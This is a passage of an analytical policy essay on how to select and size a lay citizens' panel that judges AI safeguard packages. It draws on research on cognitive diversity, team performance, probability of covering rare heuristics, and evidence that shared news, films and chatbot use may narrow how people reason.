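A panel can catch a hidden flaw if just one member spots it and the others recognise that she is right. Organisers can recruit in ways that make it more likely someone will spot it. They usually balance a lay panel by age, sex, region and education, which are easy to ask about and for outsiders to check. But the diversity-beats-ability result depends on members having different heuristics. A panel could match the census exactly while all 50 members judged a safeguard package by asking whether the developer seemed trustworthy.

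### From different lives to different heuristics

Page thinks that cognitive diversity often goes together with identity diversity, such as differences in race, gender and age. He argues that people get their heuristics from training, practice and experience, and that they often tackle a new problem by analogy with one they already know. People with different experiences therefore have different analogies to draw on.

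The difference also has to be relevant to the problem. Page's example is an engineer who wants a car to use less fuel. She will probably get good ideas from thinking about the weight of the parts, but not their colour. So a background helps with a question only if people who share it have had experiences that others lack, those experiences taught them a method that works on the question, and they think of using it. Sex might well meet these conditions for a question about maternity care, but it is much harder to name a method for improving AI safeguards that most women know and most men don't.

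Even if background is strongly linked to how people think, demographic quotas mostly help by correcting for uneven volunteering. Suppose one woman in ten would spot a certain flaw and no man would. Fifty people drawn at random from the whole population have a 7.7% chance of missing it, and a quota of exactly 25 women only lowers that to 7.2%. But if women make up just a fifth of the volunteers, a panel of fifty drawn without regard to sex has a 36% chance of missing the flaw, and the same quota reduces this to 7.2%.

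The link is also weak for averages of people's numerical estimates. *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* (de Oliveira and Nisbett, 2018) used simulations and surveys to identify three conditions that a small, socially diverse crowd must meet to outperform a homogeneous one. Social identity must predict people's judgments, the effect must be at least moderate in size, and the groups' average estimates must fall on either side of the truth. By a rough calculation, if two groups' averages are equally far from the truth on either side, mixing the groups reduces the typical error of a crowd of ten by about 5% when the averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart, and by about 22% when they are 0.5 apart. If both groups err in the same direction, the mixed crowd does worse than the better group alone. This evidence bears more on the panel's forecasts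 than on its search for better packages, because averaging doesn't let people build on each other's ideas.

### Mixed teams at work

*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 2,638 results from 615 reports. The last column below roughly converts its average correlations into something easier to picture.

| Kind of diversity | What the studies mostly measured | Correlation with performance | Chance that a team more varied than most also performs better than most |
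|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | gender and age | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | level of education and subject of degree | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | length of service and function | 0.042 | 51.3% |

Wallrich and colleagues decided in advance to treat any correlation below 0.1 as insubstantial, and all three are well below that. A 2012 meta-analysis they cite, by van Dijk and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.05 for job-related diversity and none distinguishable from zero for demographic diversity or deeper differences such as values.

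The second row is a poor test of Hong and Page's idea. Two people may search for answers in similar or different ways whether or not they share a degree. About 43% of the results came from top management teams, and a firm's profits depend on much besides how its directors think. The studies were mostly observational, so varied teams may have differed from uniform ones in other ways. They also compared more varied teams with less varied ones, whereas the argument for a lay panel compares a varied group with the ablest people.

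Wallrich and colleagues found that differences in degree, function and nationality were associated with slightly better performance, while differences in age, ethnicity, level of education and personal values had no significant effect. They suggest that the first set reflects distinct bodies of knowledge and the second mostly reflects social identity, but acknowledge that gender and length of service, which also had small positive correlations, don't quite fit. The correlation was higher for research and development teams (0.058) than for other teams (0.020), though even 0.058 accounts for only a third of 1% of the variation in performance.

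Results varied widely around these averages. For cognitive diversity, 80% of true effects should fall between −0.17 and 0.21, so variety probably helps some teams noticeably and harms others. One possible reason for harm is that members split into camps. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* lists the absence of "fault lines" among the circumstances that may make demographic diversity more useful. A fault line appears when several differences coincide, for example if all the older members of the example panel were men from the capital and all the younger ones were women from the countryside. Organisers can check for this after drawing the names and, if necessary, redraw under a rule they announced beforehand.

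### What people in different roles know

Fisheries research comes closer to measuring what the model requires, because it records how people think a system works. In *The diversity bonus in pooling local knowledge about complex problems*, Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2021) collected local people's knowledge of a striped bass fishery online and combined it into group models. They scored these against a reference model designed for managing the fishery's ecosystem. In their random experiments, groups with more diverse knowledge produced models closer to the reference, although the researchers stress that the benefit depends on combining the contributions properly.

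A related study of pike in Germany shows why. Researchers pooled the ideas of 218 anglers, angling-club managers and fisheries managers and compared the result with the knowledge of 17 fisheries biologists. According to IGB, a German freshwater research institute, the pooled result matched the best scientific knowledge almost exactly, but using only one type of person could let misconceptions accumulate. When the researchers averaged everybody together, adding people eventually made the result worse, because widely shared beliefs outweighed specialised ones. When they averaged within each type first and then took the median across types, adding people kept improving the result. Over 94% of the people surveyed were men, and the groups didn't differ significantly in average age, so balancing a panel by age and sex would not have ensured a mix of anglers and fisheries managers.

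Both studies support the claim that people in different roles know different things and that pooling their knowledge helps. They can't show that a lay group beats specialists, because they used expert knowledge as the standard and a lay group could at best match it.

For *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?*, Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray (2021) asked 33 fishers, tourism representatives, campaigners, managers and scientists connected with cod fishing in the western Baltic to draw maps of what affects what. In all five groups, people's maps differed more from those of other groups than from each other's, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The researchers then generated 100 samples of virtual people based on the real maps and found a correlation of 0.74 between the mix of roles in a sample and the variety of its maps.

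That figure is far higher than any in the workplace studies, but it measures something different, which is how roles relate to variety of thinking. Aminpour and colleagues did not test whether the more varied groups performed better. The real sample was also only 33 people. They form 528 pairs, but each person appears in 32 of them, so a test that treats the pairs as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

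Stier and colleagues found in 2017 that experts' views of an ecosystem varied regardless of their type of expertise. Aminpour and colleagues reply that such studies can hide real differences by making people build their maps from a fixed list of concepts. This seems plausible, and it is a reason to give potential panel members an open question rather than boxes to tick.

### Experiments with thinking style

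Experimenters can also create cognitive diversity directly. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports three experiments in which some people made judgments intuitively and others analytically. Crowds that mixed the two kinds of judgment were more accurate than crowds of either kind alone. In the third experiment, the analytical judgments were individually more accurate, but replacing some of them with intuitive ones still improved the crowd. In the first two experiments, intuitive and analytical judges shared fewer errors than judges who used the same process, which probably explains the gain.

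Because the experimenters controlled how people thought, this is better causal evidence than a correlation across companies. It again concerns averages, but it suggests that organisers can get some variety without recruiting for it. They could ask half the members for a first impression of each package and the other half for a written analysis.

Demographic variety may also help people who all think alike. *Hidden figures* describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which people traded imaginary property online, in markets they knew were either ethnically mixed or uniform. They couldn't see who had made which offer. Prices in the mixed markets fitted true values 58% better. One explanation is that people trust others less when they expect them to be different, so they check more carefully and copy fewer mistakes. If that also happens on a panel, balancing it by background would improve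 how members compare packages, even if it added no new heuristics. The effect may be weaker on a panel, though, because members who have spent time together may be less suspicious of each other than traders with money at stake.

### Worry about AI is not a heuristic

An AI panel with equal numbers of worried and unworried people may not include different ways of thinking, because attitudes, like forecasts, are conclusions. For instance, we can't tell from the nine-year gap between the public's and the superforecasters' forecasts for eight-hour tasks whether the two groups reasoned differently or used the same reasoning with different information. Balancing the panel by attitude could still reassure outsiders that nobody has rigged it.

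Differences in worry between men and women, or between old and young, tell organisers even less. Suppose 60% of women and 45% of men say that AI worries them. Someone who guessed each person's answer from their sex would be right 57.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% if they always guessed "worried". And a worried woman and an unworried man may both imagine a terrorist using AI to design a virus and disagree only about how likely this is, in which case seating them together doesn't give the panel a second way of thinking about the problem.

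To separate the two, a survey can ask people to describe, step by step, how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and which step would be easiest to stop. Readers who can't see the writer's identity can record who or what starts the trouble (a user, a developer, a government or the system itself), what fails, and where the writer would intervene. The analysis should compare equally worried men and women. If they describe different routes, their reasoning differs. With 200 people in each group, a difference of less than about ten percentage points could easily be due to chance.

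### Experience that might help

Some kinds of experience have an obvious connection with safeguards:

| Experience | Question it might prompt about a package |
|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Could a single fault disable two safeguards at once? |
| Nursing | Will staff still react to the fiftieth false alarm of the week? |
| Fraud investigation | Who can alter the test records, and who would notice? |
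| Military command | Who decides if the person in charge can't be reached? |
| Living under failed institutions | What happens if the inspector takes bribes? |

The evidence for these is indirect, since none of the studies involved AI. The fisheries studies suggest that people in different roles understand a system differently, and the workplace studies found a small benefit from mixing functions. Analogies from a person's own work can also mislead. An officer may assume that people will carry out an order, and a fraud investigator may look for a culprit when the real danger is an accident.

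Organisers can test the connection before relying on it. They could give 30 nurses and 30 people in other jobs the same flawed package and ask how each would improve it. If 40% of the nurses and 10% of the others pointed out that staff would start to ignore the alarms, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the two groups made the same suggestions, organisers would need another reason to reserve a seat for a nurse.

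### Three ways to fill 50 seats

Suppose 500 people volunteer for the example panel. The government could draw 50 names at random, draw them within demographic quotas, or ask all 500 to complete an open reasoning task and then draw names from each group of people who reasoned similarly.

| Method | Extra work | What it does for the panel | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lottery | almost none | gives every volunteer the same 10% chance | reproduces any imbalance among the volunteers |
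| Demographically balanced lottery | a short form | makes the panel resemble the population on traits anyone can check | may add few heuristics |
| Lottery balanced on reasoning | about 100 hours of reading, plus supervision | includes rare ways of thinking | organisers decide who thinks alike |

For the third method, volunteers could spend 20 minutes explaining what might go wrong with a mediocre package and how they would change it. They should be able to answer aloud, or the task will favour people who write well. The session should be supervised so that they can't ask a chatbot, which could make different people's answers look alike. Two readers then sort the answers by the method each volunteer used, ignoring the answer's quality and which package the volunteer prefers. At six minutes an answer, this takes the two of them 100 hours.

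The sorting has to separate how people search from what they value. *The Development and Validation of a Cognitive Diversity Scale* offers a 15-item questionnaire for Chinese research teams, but its definition of cognitive diversity includes values and preferences as well as thinking styles. Members chosen for different values may score the same answer differently. Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan (2024), in *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*, simulated 1,000 problem solvers whose skills made the same answer worth more to some than to others. On simple problems, this variety always slowed the group down. On complex ones, it lowered the average result when each solver had about four contacts and raised it when each had about 40.

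Organisers should also check that their categories reflect real differences in how people think. The two readers should usually agree on a volunteer's category, and volunteers who repeat the task with a different package should mostly land in the same one. People in different categories should also tend to notice different flaws. If the categories fail these checks, a lottery based on them costs more than a simple lottery and is no more likely to recruit people who think differently.

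The third method helps more when some useful ways of thinking are rare. Suppose there are ten, each volunteer uses one, and five of the ten are common. If 4% of volunteers use each of the other five, a panel chosen by simple lottery will include someone who uses each way of thinking in about 93% of cases on average (its coverage), so sorting the answers adds little. If only 1% use each, average coverage falls to about 70%. Reserving two seats for each way of thinking would bring it close to 100%.

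Those reserved seats make the lottery less equal. In the second case, about five volunteers compete for each rare group's two seats, so each has a 40% chance. Each common group has 95 volunteers for eight seats, so each volunteer has about an 8% chance. Demographic quotas can be similarly unequal. If 50 of the 500 volunteers left school early and a quota reserves 15 seats for them, each has a 30% chance, while everyone else has about an 8% chance.

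The public may still accept the second inequality more easily than the first. Anybody can count how many members left school early, but a rejected volunteer can't check a reader's judgment that she thinks like 94 other people. An official who favoured one package could also define the categories to admit its supporters. Publishing the task and categories before anyone volunteers and having outsiders do the sorting would help, but some people will still suspect that citizens chosen for how they think were chosen to reach a particular answer.

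For the example panel, a sensible compromise is to fill 40 seats by demographically balanced lottery and reserve the last ten for ways of thinking that the first 40 lack, drawing names by lot within each. After the draw, the readers' notes can also help organisers decide who sits together. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) reports simulations in which groups did best when solvers with different search methods were neighbours. Solvers who started with the same knowledge did better in the long run when they were close together, because the group then kept its variety of ideas for longer. Organisers could therefore seat people who use different methods at every table, while letting people who know the same things start out together.

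## Decide how many people to include

Good seating helps a panel use the heuristics it already has. Organisers could add more heuristics by inviting more people. Landemore bases her case for democracy on this idea, which seems to favour a panel of 500 over one of 50.

### From diversity to numbers

Her numbers-trump-ability argument has four steps:

1. When a group works on a hard problem, differences in how members think matter more than each member's ability. Landemore takes this from Hong and Page.
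2. Larger groups contain more of these differences. If 12 people are more cognitively diverse than one, she reasons, then 43 are more diverse than 12, and 123 or 500 more diverse still.
3. So, all else equal, a larger group is smarter than a smaller one.
4. A whole country can't hold one discussion, so it should pick a random sample, which preserves the public's variety on a smaller scale.

Landemore uses "all else equal" to mean that the larger group must not disagree more about values, find it harder to communicate or need more time. In practice, all three problems tend to get worse as a group grows. Twenty hours of discussion in one room gives 50 people 24 minutes each to speak, but 500 people only 2.4 minutes each. She makes an exception only for ability, because she thinks extra people can be worth having even if they lower the average, "at least up to a point".

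Landemore sometimes calls this a theorem, but she has not proved it. In her 2013 article she says only that it "seems possible" to generalise Hong and Page's result in this way. Kelly (2014), in *Democracy as the rule of a small many*, quotes a passage from her book that begins "I hypothesize, very simply", and Romaniega says that it is not a theorem. Later formal work supports the first step more than the second. Bendor and Page (2019), in *Optimal team composition for tool‐based problem solving*, model teams whose members differ in their skill with various tools, and find that cognitively diverse teams are more likely to solve a problem. This is a reason to include people with different tools, but doing so may or may not require a large team.

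In one of Landemore's examples, just three members of the French parliament choose a city for a pilot programme. The first proposes Marseille, worth 7 out of 10, the second improves on it with Paris (8), and the third suggests a smaller city, Grenoble (9). This reminds the first of Caen (10). A fourth member who thought like any of these three would have added nothing.

Adding people doesn't favour the less able group in particular, either. On Hong and Page's ring, doubling the size of both groups helped the best solvers more than the random ones, because the random group had already covered most of the useful steps. A government persuaded by the argument for larger groups has as much reason to invite more specialists as more residents.

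### How coverage grows

The second step is the easiest to make precise. Suppose a share q of the public has a certain heuristic. One randomly chosen person lacks it with probability 1 − q, and n people chosen independently all lack it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them has it is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If there are 20 equally common heuristics and each person has one, then q is 5% for each of them. The formula also gives the panel's average coverage, because every heuristic has the same chance of appearing:

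| People on the panel | Average coverage | Chance that no heuristic is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0% |
| 50 | 92% | 16% |
| 100 | over 99% | 89% |

Going from ten people to 50 adds about 52 percentage points of coverage, and the next 50 people add only seven. Those seven points may still matter. The theorem requires that for every answer short of the best, somebody on the panel can improve it, and the last column shows that a panel of 50 will usually lack one or two of the 20 heuristics. This is a problem only if the panel's other heuristics can't improve the answers that the missing ones would have improved.

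People probably have more than one heuristic each, so a small panel would cover more of them. If everyone has three of the 20, ten people cover about 80% on average.

The formula assumes that the organisers draw people independently from the whole public. If they draw from volunteers, q is the share of volunteers who have the heuristic. Members who all rely on the same few sources may also have fewer heuristics between them than the same number of people with more varied sources.

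### When the useful heuristic is rare

Suppose a safeguard package has a gap that people can spot only if they know how to check whether an AI system behaves differently when it can detect a test. If one adult in 10,000 knows how, a panel of 50 has a 0.5% chance of including such a person, and a panel of 500 has a 5% chance. The panel would need about 7,000 people for a 50% chance and about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

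In a country of 50 million adults, 5,000 people would have this knowledge, and the government could invite one of them. If one AI specialist in ten has it, a random sample of 50 specialists would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one person who does. So for a rare technical heuristic, where organisers recruit matters far more than how many people they invite.

Kelly imagines an extreme version of this problem, in which a large population contains every possible way of thinking but 99.99% of people share the same one. A panel of 50 drawn from it would have a 99.5% chance of consisting entirely of people who think alike. Kelly's conclusion that Landemore's argument works only if ways of thinking are evenly spread is too strong, because the chance of including any heuristic that some but not all people have, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, rises with n. With a spread as uneven as Kelly's, extra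 people still help, but so slowly that no practical panel would be large enough.

Landemore prefers a lottery to picking people with rare perspectives, but she has in mind a legislature that can't foresee its problems. She mentions convening a separate assembly for each issue, like the example panel, but sets this aside because she wants to keep a general legislature. She also describes an exception, a 2001 Deliberative Poll in Australia on the future of Aboriginal people, where the organisers deliberately included a larger share of Aboriginal people than the less than 3% they made up in the population. She thinks such cases are unusual because the organisers knew the question in advance and could identify a small group with a relevant perspective.

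The example panel's organisers can likewise identify some of the people they need by their jobs. Her worry still applies to heuristics nobody has thought of, but a lottery is a reasonable way to look for those if they aren't too rare. People who would ask what happens when the night shift ignores an alarm, or how a company might hide a bad result, may be more common than one in 10,000.

### Many people or everybody

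Elsewhere, Landemore claims that democracy has an advantage over "any variant of the rule of the few". In *Is Democracy Going Out of Fashion?* (2016), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan replies that the serious alternative to rule by everybody is rule by almost everybody. A country that stopped only the least informed 5% of citizens from voting would still have a very large and varied electorate, and Hong and Page's theorem does not imply that 200 million voters do better than 195 million. He adds that a class of economics doctoral students might together know more than a star professor, but the professor might easily know more economics than a whole high school. Brennan takes the theorem as a reason to make the group of knowledgeable decision-makers larger and more diverse.

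He is right that the argument for including many people doesn't show that everyone should be included. How much a panel loses by excluding people depends on what they know. Suppose 2% of adults have some useful heuristic. If half of them are in the excluded 5%, a panel of 50 drawn from everyone else has a 41% chance of including someone with the heuristic, compared with 64% for a panel drawn from the whole public. If none of them are in the excluded group, the exclusion slightly raises the chance. An organiser who wants to screen people out should therefore ask whether those who fail the test have had experiences that the others lack.

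Ancell (2016) goes further in *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)*, arguing that Hong and Page's results suggest at least some non-democratic alternatives would outperform democracy. This fits Hong and Page's remark that an ideal group would be both able and diverse, since a lottery doesn't select directly for either. Landemore's point about unforeseeable problems is a much weaker reply when a government has one question and can test the candidates on it.

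Comparing groups by size also ignores how they gather information. A regulator with ten members can hold hearings, commission tests and read hundreds of submissions, so it may have access to far more heuristics than its members have themselves. But it may misjudge which submissions matter, or consult only people it already agrees with. A lay panel can also call witnesses, so a fair comparison would give both groups the same access to outside help. A panel of 50 that hears one briefing may well have access to fewer heuristics than a committee of ten with a research staff.

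Romaniega thinks Landemore's premises better support a threshold of ability, but also suggests a milder option as a starting point for experiments with voting. It would exclude nobody but give extra weight to people who are likely to reason better. Either approach helps only if the organisers can measure the relevant kind of ability. For example, a threshold on school grades could exclude the panel's night-shift workers without making the panel any better at comparing packages.

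### When a larger group does worse

Experiments give a rough idea of where such a threshold might lie. In Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018), *The more the merrier?*, 296 people online each worked alone on one of two kinds of puzzle. One was to find a route that visits every point on a map exactly once and returns to the start. The other was a two-player game in which they had to find a move that guaranteed a win. Under a fifth of participants solved the hard version of either. They then judged whether some proposed answers were correct, and the people who had failed to solve the puzzle did very differently on the two kinds:

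| | Route puzzle | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 88% | 36% |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 94% | 45% |

Amir and colleagues used these figures to simulate groups that decide by majority. Performance on the route puzzle kept improving as groups grew, but performance on the game peaked at 12 members. In a group of 12, somebody has usually already found the winning move, and each extra member makes a majority less likely to accept it.

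Adding people helps in the long run if the average member, counting those who solved the problem, judges more than half of the proposals correctly. Suppose one person in ten can solve a problem and always recognises the right answer. The others then have to judge correctly more than 44% of the time. If they manage only 40%, the best group size is nine. By the same formula, that group succeeds about 10% of the time, no more often than one person working alone, and a group of 51 succeeds about 8% of the time. Making the group smaller doesn't solve the problem, because its members judge proposals too poorly for a group of any size to be useful.

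Choosing a safeguard package seems more like the game than the route puzzle. You can check a route by following it once, but to check a move you have to consider how the opponent might reply, what you would do next, and so on. Judging a cap on computing power similarly means asking how developers would try to get round it and how the regulator would respond. But the participants never spoke to each other, and someone who had found the winning move might have been able to explain it to the others. Amir and colleagues suggest letting the crowd propose answers and experts choose among them. This would keep the benefit of a large group when its members are good at having ideas but bad at judging them.

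### Representatives and full deliberation

Several of the researchers who smoothed Hong and Page's ring have since studied whether everyone should deliberate together. *The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation* (Berger, Singer and colleagues, 2026) simulates 169 agents trying to decide whether a proposition is true. There are 500 reasons for or against it, each with a strength, and the side with the greater total strength is correct. Each agent starts with seven of these reasons.

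In full deliberation, one agent at a time shares a reason with all the others. In the alternative, 13 cells of 13 agents talk separately for half the time. Each cell then produces one representative, who adopts seven of the strongest reasons its members hold. The 13 representatives talk for the other half.

When agents remember everything and the reasons vary moderately in strength, representatives do about 4% better than full deliberation after five rounds, but full deliberation does about 6% better after 1,000. The longer discussion gives all 169 agents time to hear reasons that the representatives never receive. When a few reasons are far stronger than the rest, full deliberation does not overtake the representatives within 1,000 rounds.

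Results also change when agents can remember only seven reasons. If they forget the weakest ones, representatives do better in short discussions and the two methods tie in long ones. If they prefer to forget reasons against their current view, both the cells and the full group soon get stuck, and no agent changes its mind after 90 rounds. Forming a new group of representatives mixes the reasons again and restarts the discussion. After 1,000 rounds, the representatives lead by about 1% to 5% on average, depending on how much the reasons vary.

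Berger and colleagues also find that representatives have an advantage when the evidence is closely balanced. This offers little encouragement for a question as disputed as AI risk, because the statistical model behind the finding explains less than 0.5% of the variation in the results.

The representatives do well because 169 agents have already compared their reasons, so this result does not support inviting 13 people instead of 169. By the coverage formula, 169 agents with seven reasons each together hold about 91% of the 500 reasons, while 13 hold about 17%. The model supports inviting many people, dividing them into small groups, and having each group pass its best reasons to a group of representatives. Germany used a similar structure, called planning cells, in 1987, when citizens discussed a new telecommunications standard.

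The model also makes this easier than it would be in practice. All the agents agree on how strong each reason is and which side it favours, and no representative distorts what their cell said. The agents also pool evidence to answer a yes-or-no question, whereas the example panel has to search for better packages.

### A rule for panel size

The numbers argument is a good reason to prefer 50 residents to ten when the heuristics that would improve a safeguard package are fairly common. It gives no reason to expect a lay panel of any practical size to contain the rare technical ones. Organisers can therefore begin by deciding how rare a heuristic they want the lottery to catch. For a 95% chance of including it, they need about 3/q people:

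| Share of the public with the heuristic | People needed for an even chance | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 14 | 59 |
| 1 in 50 | 35 | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 7,000 | about 30,000 |

Before choosing a number, the organisers should check two other things. The first is whether members can recognise the better of two packages. The organisers can test this with pairs like those in the seeded test, made as difficult as possible while they are still sure of the answers. If members get fewer than half right, the organisers should improve the briefing or let somebody else make the final choice before they consider adding people. The second is whether everyone will have time to contribute. Twenty hours in groups of ten gives each person two hours to speak, however many groups there are,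 but somebody then has to pass the best ideas between groups.

If the panel also has to resemble the public, it may need to be larger. DemocracySpot's *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* treats sample size as one of the three main challenges of random selection. In a simple lottery for 50 seats, a group making up 10% of the population has about an 11% chance of getting two seats or fewer. Quotas can correct this for a few traits, but not for every combination of them.

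For the example panel, about 60 people would catch most heuristics that one adult in 20 has. If the government can run 15 groups of ten and combine their ideas properly, 150 people would catch most heuristics that one adult in 50 has. Beyond that, the money would usually be better spent on finding particular people who have knowledge the panel lacks.

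## Check whether members draw on the same sources

If one adult in 20 has a particular heuristic, a panel of about 60 people will probably include someone who has it. But if most people learned about AI from the same films, headlines and chatbot answers, distinct heuristics may be rarer than the members' varied jobs suggest. A nurse and a fraud investigator on the example panel might then look for the same flaw in a safeguard package.

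### Changing opinions and narrowing heuristics

A common source can change what people conclude without changing how they search. Suppose a documentary makes all 50 members more worried about AI, so they start by favouring a stricter package. The nurse still asks about false alarms and the fraud investigator still asks who can alter the test records, so they can improve the package in different ways.

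Now suppose they have all seen a film in which a machine resists being switched off. Each member checks whether a package includes a reliable off switch and looks no further. They may still disagree as much as before about how likely such a machine is, but they all get stuck at the same packages.

A survey of attitudes would detect the documentary's effect but not the film's. Persuasion experiments have the same limitation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some participants discussed immigration or the minimum wage with a chatbot from one of four companies, while others watched a human advocate or an unrelated video. The researchers then measured participants' attitudes to the policy, which can't show whether they had begun to reason alike.

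### How much coverage a common heuristic costs

When 20 heuristics are equally common and each member uses one, a panel of 50 covers about 92% of them on average. If four in five people instead default to the same heuristic and the rest are spread evenly over all 20, coverage is much lower. Each of the other 19 heuristics is then used by 1% of people instead of 5%, so the panel has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ chance of including it, or 39.5%. The panel is almost certain to include the common one, so average coverage is (1 + 19 × 0.395)/20, or about 43%.

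| Share of people who default to one heuristic | Average coverage with 50 people | People needed for 92% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92% | 50 |
| 50% | 73% | about 100 |
| 80% | 43% | about 250 |
| 90% | 26% | about 500 |

This assumes that the default is the only heuristic a person has. Someone who thinks first of an off switch may also have an idea from her own work. If everyone who defaults also has an idea of her own, and these ideas are spread evenly, coverage goes back up to about 93%. So coverage depends heavily on whether the heuristic from a common source has replaced people's other heuristics or just comes to mind first.

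### News

News stories about AI seldom deal with catastrophe. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compares coverage in six regions. In North America, 50.9% of the coverage concerned societal risks, 32.9% legal and rights-related risks, and only 6.7% existential risks (the categories overlap). The share for existential risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. Somebody who follows AI in the news may therefore have read very few detailed accounts of how a catastrophe could happen, and could base their whole picture of it on one memorable story.

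The emphasis of AI news coverage also changes over time. In 2018, nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that dangers and risks took up a larger share of coverage after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Members who formed their picture of AI at different times may therefore be picturing different things.

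All this evidence is about what outlets published, so organisers can't use it to learn what their members have read, or whether two readers of the same article would look for the same flaw in a package.

### Films and fiction

The evidence on fiction is weaker still. For a thesis at the London School of Economics, Horvathova analysed how science-fiction narratives meet real-world claims in British news articles about AI as an existential risk. She didn't study the articles' readers, so the thesis can't show that films shape people's beliefs about AI, let alone their heuristics.

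Organisers could test this directly and fairly cheaply. They could show a film about a runaway machine to 100 volunteers, chosen at random from 200, and an unrelated film to the rest. A week later, all 200 would suggest improvements to the same package. If the first group made stricter suggestions but just as many different ones as the second group, the film would have changed only their opinions. If the first group made fewer different suggestions, that would be evidence that the film had narrowed their search for improvements.

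### Chatbots

Researchers have studied chatbots much more directly. More than a billion people have adopted large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that people most often use them to write, edit and generate ideas.

People who use these systems tend to have better ideas individually but less varied ideas as a group. In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined earlier experiments and found that AI assistance raised people's creative performance by about a quarter of a standard deviation and lowered the diversity of their ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. By a rough conversion, an assisted idea would be less distinctive than an unassisted one about 73% of the time. The diversity estimate comes from only six experiments with 1,017 participants, on tasks such as writing stories and proposing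 research or business ideas.

These ideas might be alike only because people copy what is on the screen. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether the similarity lasted after people stopped using the tool. They had 31 students use ChatGPT for five days of creative tasks while 30 others worked alone. Thirty days after the experiment, everybody listed uses for a sponge without help. The former users were no more creative than the others, but their answers were more alike (average similarity was 0.39, against 0.33 for the others). This result comes closest to showing a lasting change in heuristics, but it is from one small experiment, and comparing answers in pairs can overstate certainty, as with the maps of the Baltic cod fishery.

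Using several companies' chatbots may not restore the variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and found that different models' answers were 71% to 82% similar on average. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, object that nobody collected human answers for comparison. They also found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues used, just because both answered the same request. Pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

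Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and 36 other images, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, appeared less often. The river's share is close to the four in five in the example panel, although some answers offered several metaphors at once. If 50 members each asked one of these models, about 40 would get a river. But the models could already produce the rarer images, and Schaeffer and colleagues could raise the measured variety just by changing the prompt.

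In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared human essays from 195 New York Times debates on public questions with essays that five companies' models wrote on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Even when asked for varied essays, a typical model produced only about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five companies' models produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that a single person had made. The second figure matters more for a panel, because rare ideas are the ones it is likely to lack.

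The human figure probably overstates how varied ordinary people are. The newspaper invited its contributors, and an editor planning a debate has good reason to pick people who will say different things. Fifty residents answering the same question without a chatbot might repeat one another much more than those writers did.

A chatbot's maker may also have an interest in the panel's question. The four companies in the persuasion experiment (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) all train advanced systems, so strict safeguards could cost them money. None of these experiments shows that a company has shaped its chatbot's answers about AI safeguards, but a member can't easily rule it out. Organisers could remove one safeguard that would be expensive for developers from a package, then ask several chatbots to improve the package. If the chatbots repeatedly fail to suggest that safeguard but do suggest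 cheaper ones when those are removed, members who rely on them may miss it too.

### When variety beats expertise, and when it doesn't

It isn't always better for members to use different sources, because some sources are bad. Duijf models this for small groups that face a yes-or-no question. The example panel has to find a package as well as judge one, but members face a yes-or-no question each time they decide whether a proposed change is an improvement.

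In the model, each source has a fixed probability of supplying evidence for the right answer. A member's heuristic is the set of sources she consults, and she believes whatever most of them support.

Duijf gives two examples with 18 sources and teams of three, in which each member consults three sources. In the first, four sources are right 60% of the time and the other 14 are right 59% of the time. The most able members all choose their three from the top four, so their team has four pieces of evidence. A team whose members share no sources has nine. By a quick calculation, if each team pools its evidence and settles ties by tossing a coin, the able team is right about 65% of the time and the varied team about 71%. In the second example, the four good sources are right 90% of the time and the others are no better than chance. The able team does very well, while a varied team that consults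 only the poor sources is right half the time.

His simulations use teams of nine whose members consult five sources each, out of 13 or 17. The sources' reliabilities are evenly spaced over a range of 20 percentage points:

| Average reliability of the sources | Range | Which team does better |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% to 65% | experts |
| 60% | 50% to 70% | experts |
| 65% | 55% to 75% | usually experts |
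| 70% | 60% to 80% | varied team |
| 75% | 65% to 85% | varied team |

The pattern is nearly the same whether members vote, pool all their evidence, or pool it but give extra weight to anything that several people repeat. The nine experts overlap so much that together they use only nine sources. When they vote, they beat their best member by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the other eight add very little. But where the sources are poor, their best member alone still does better than the varied team.

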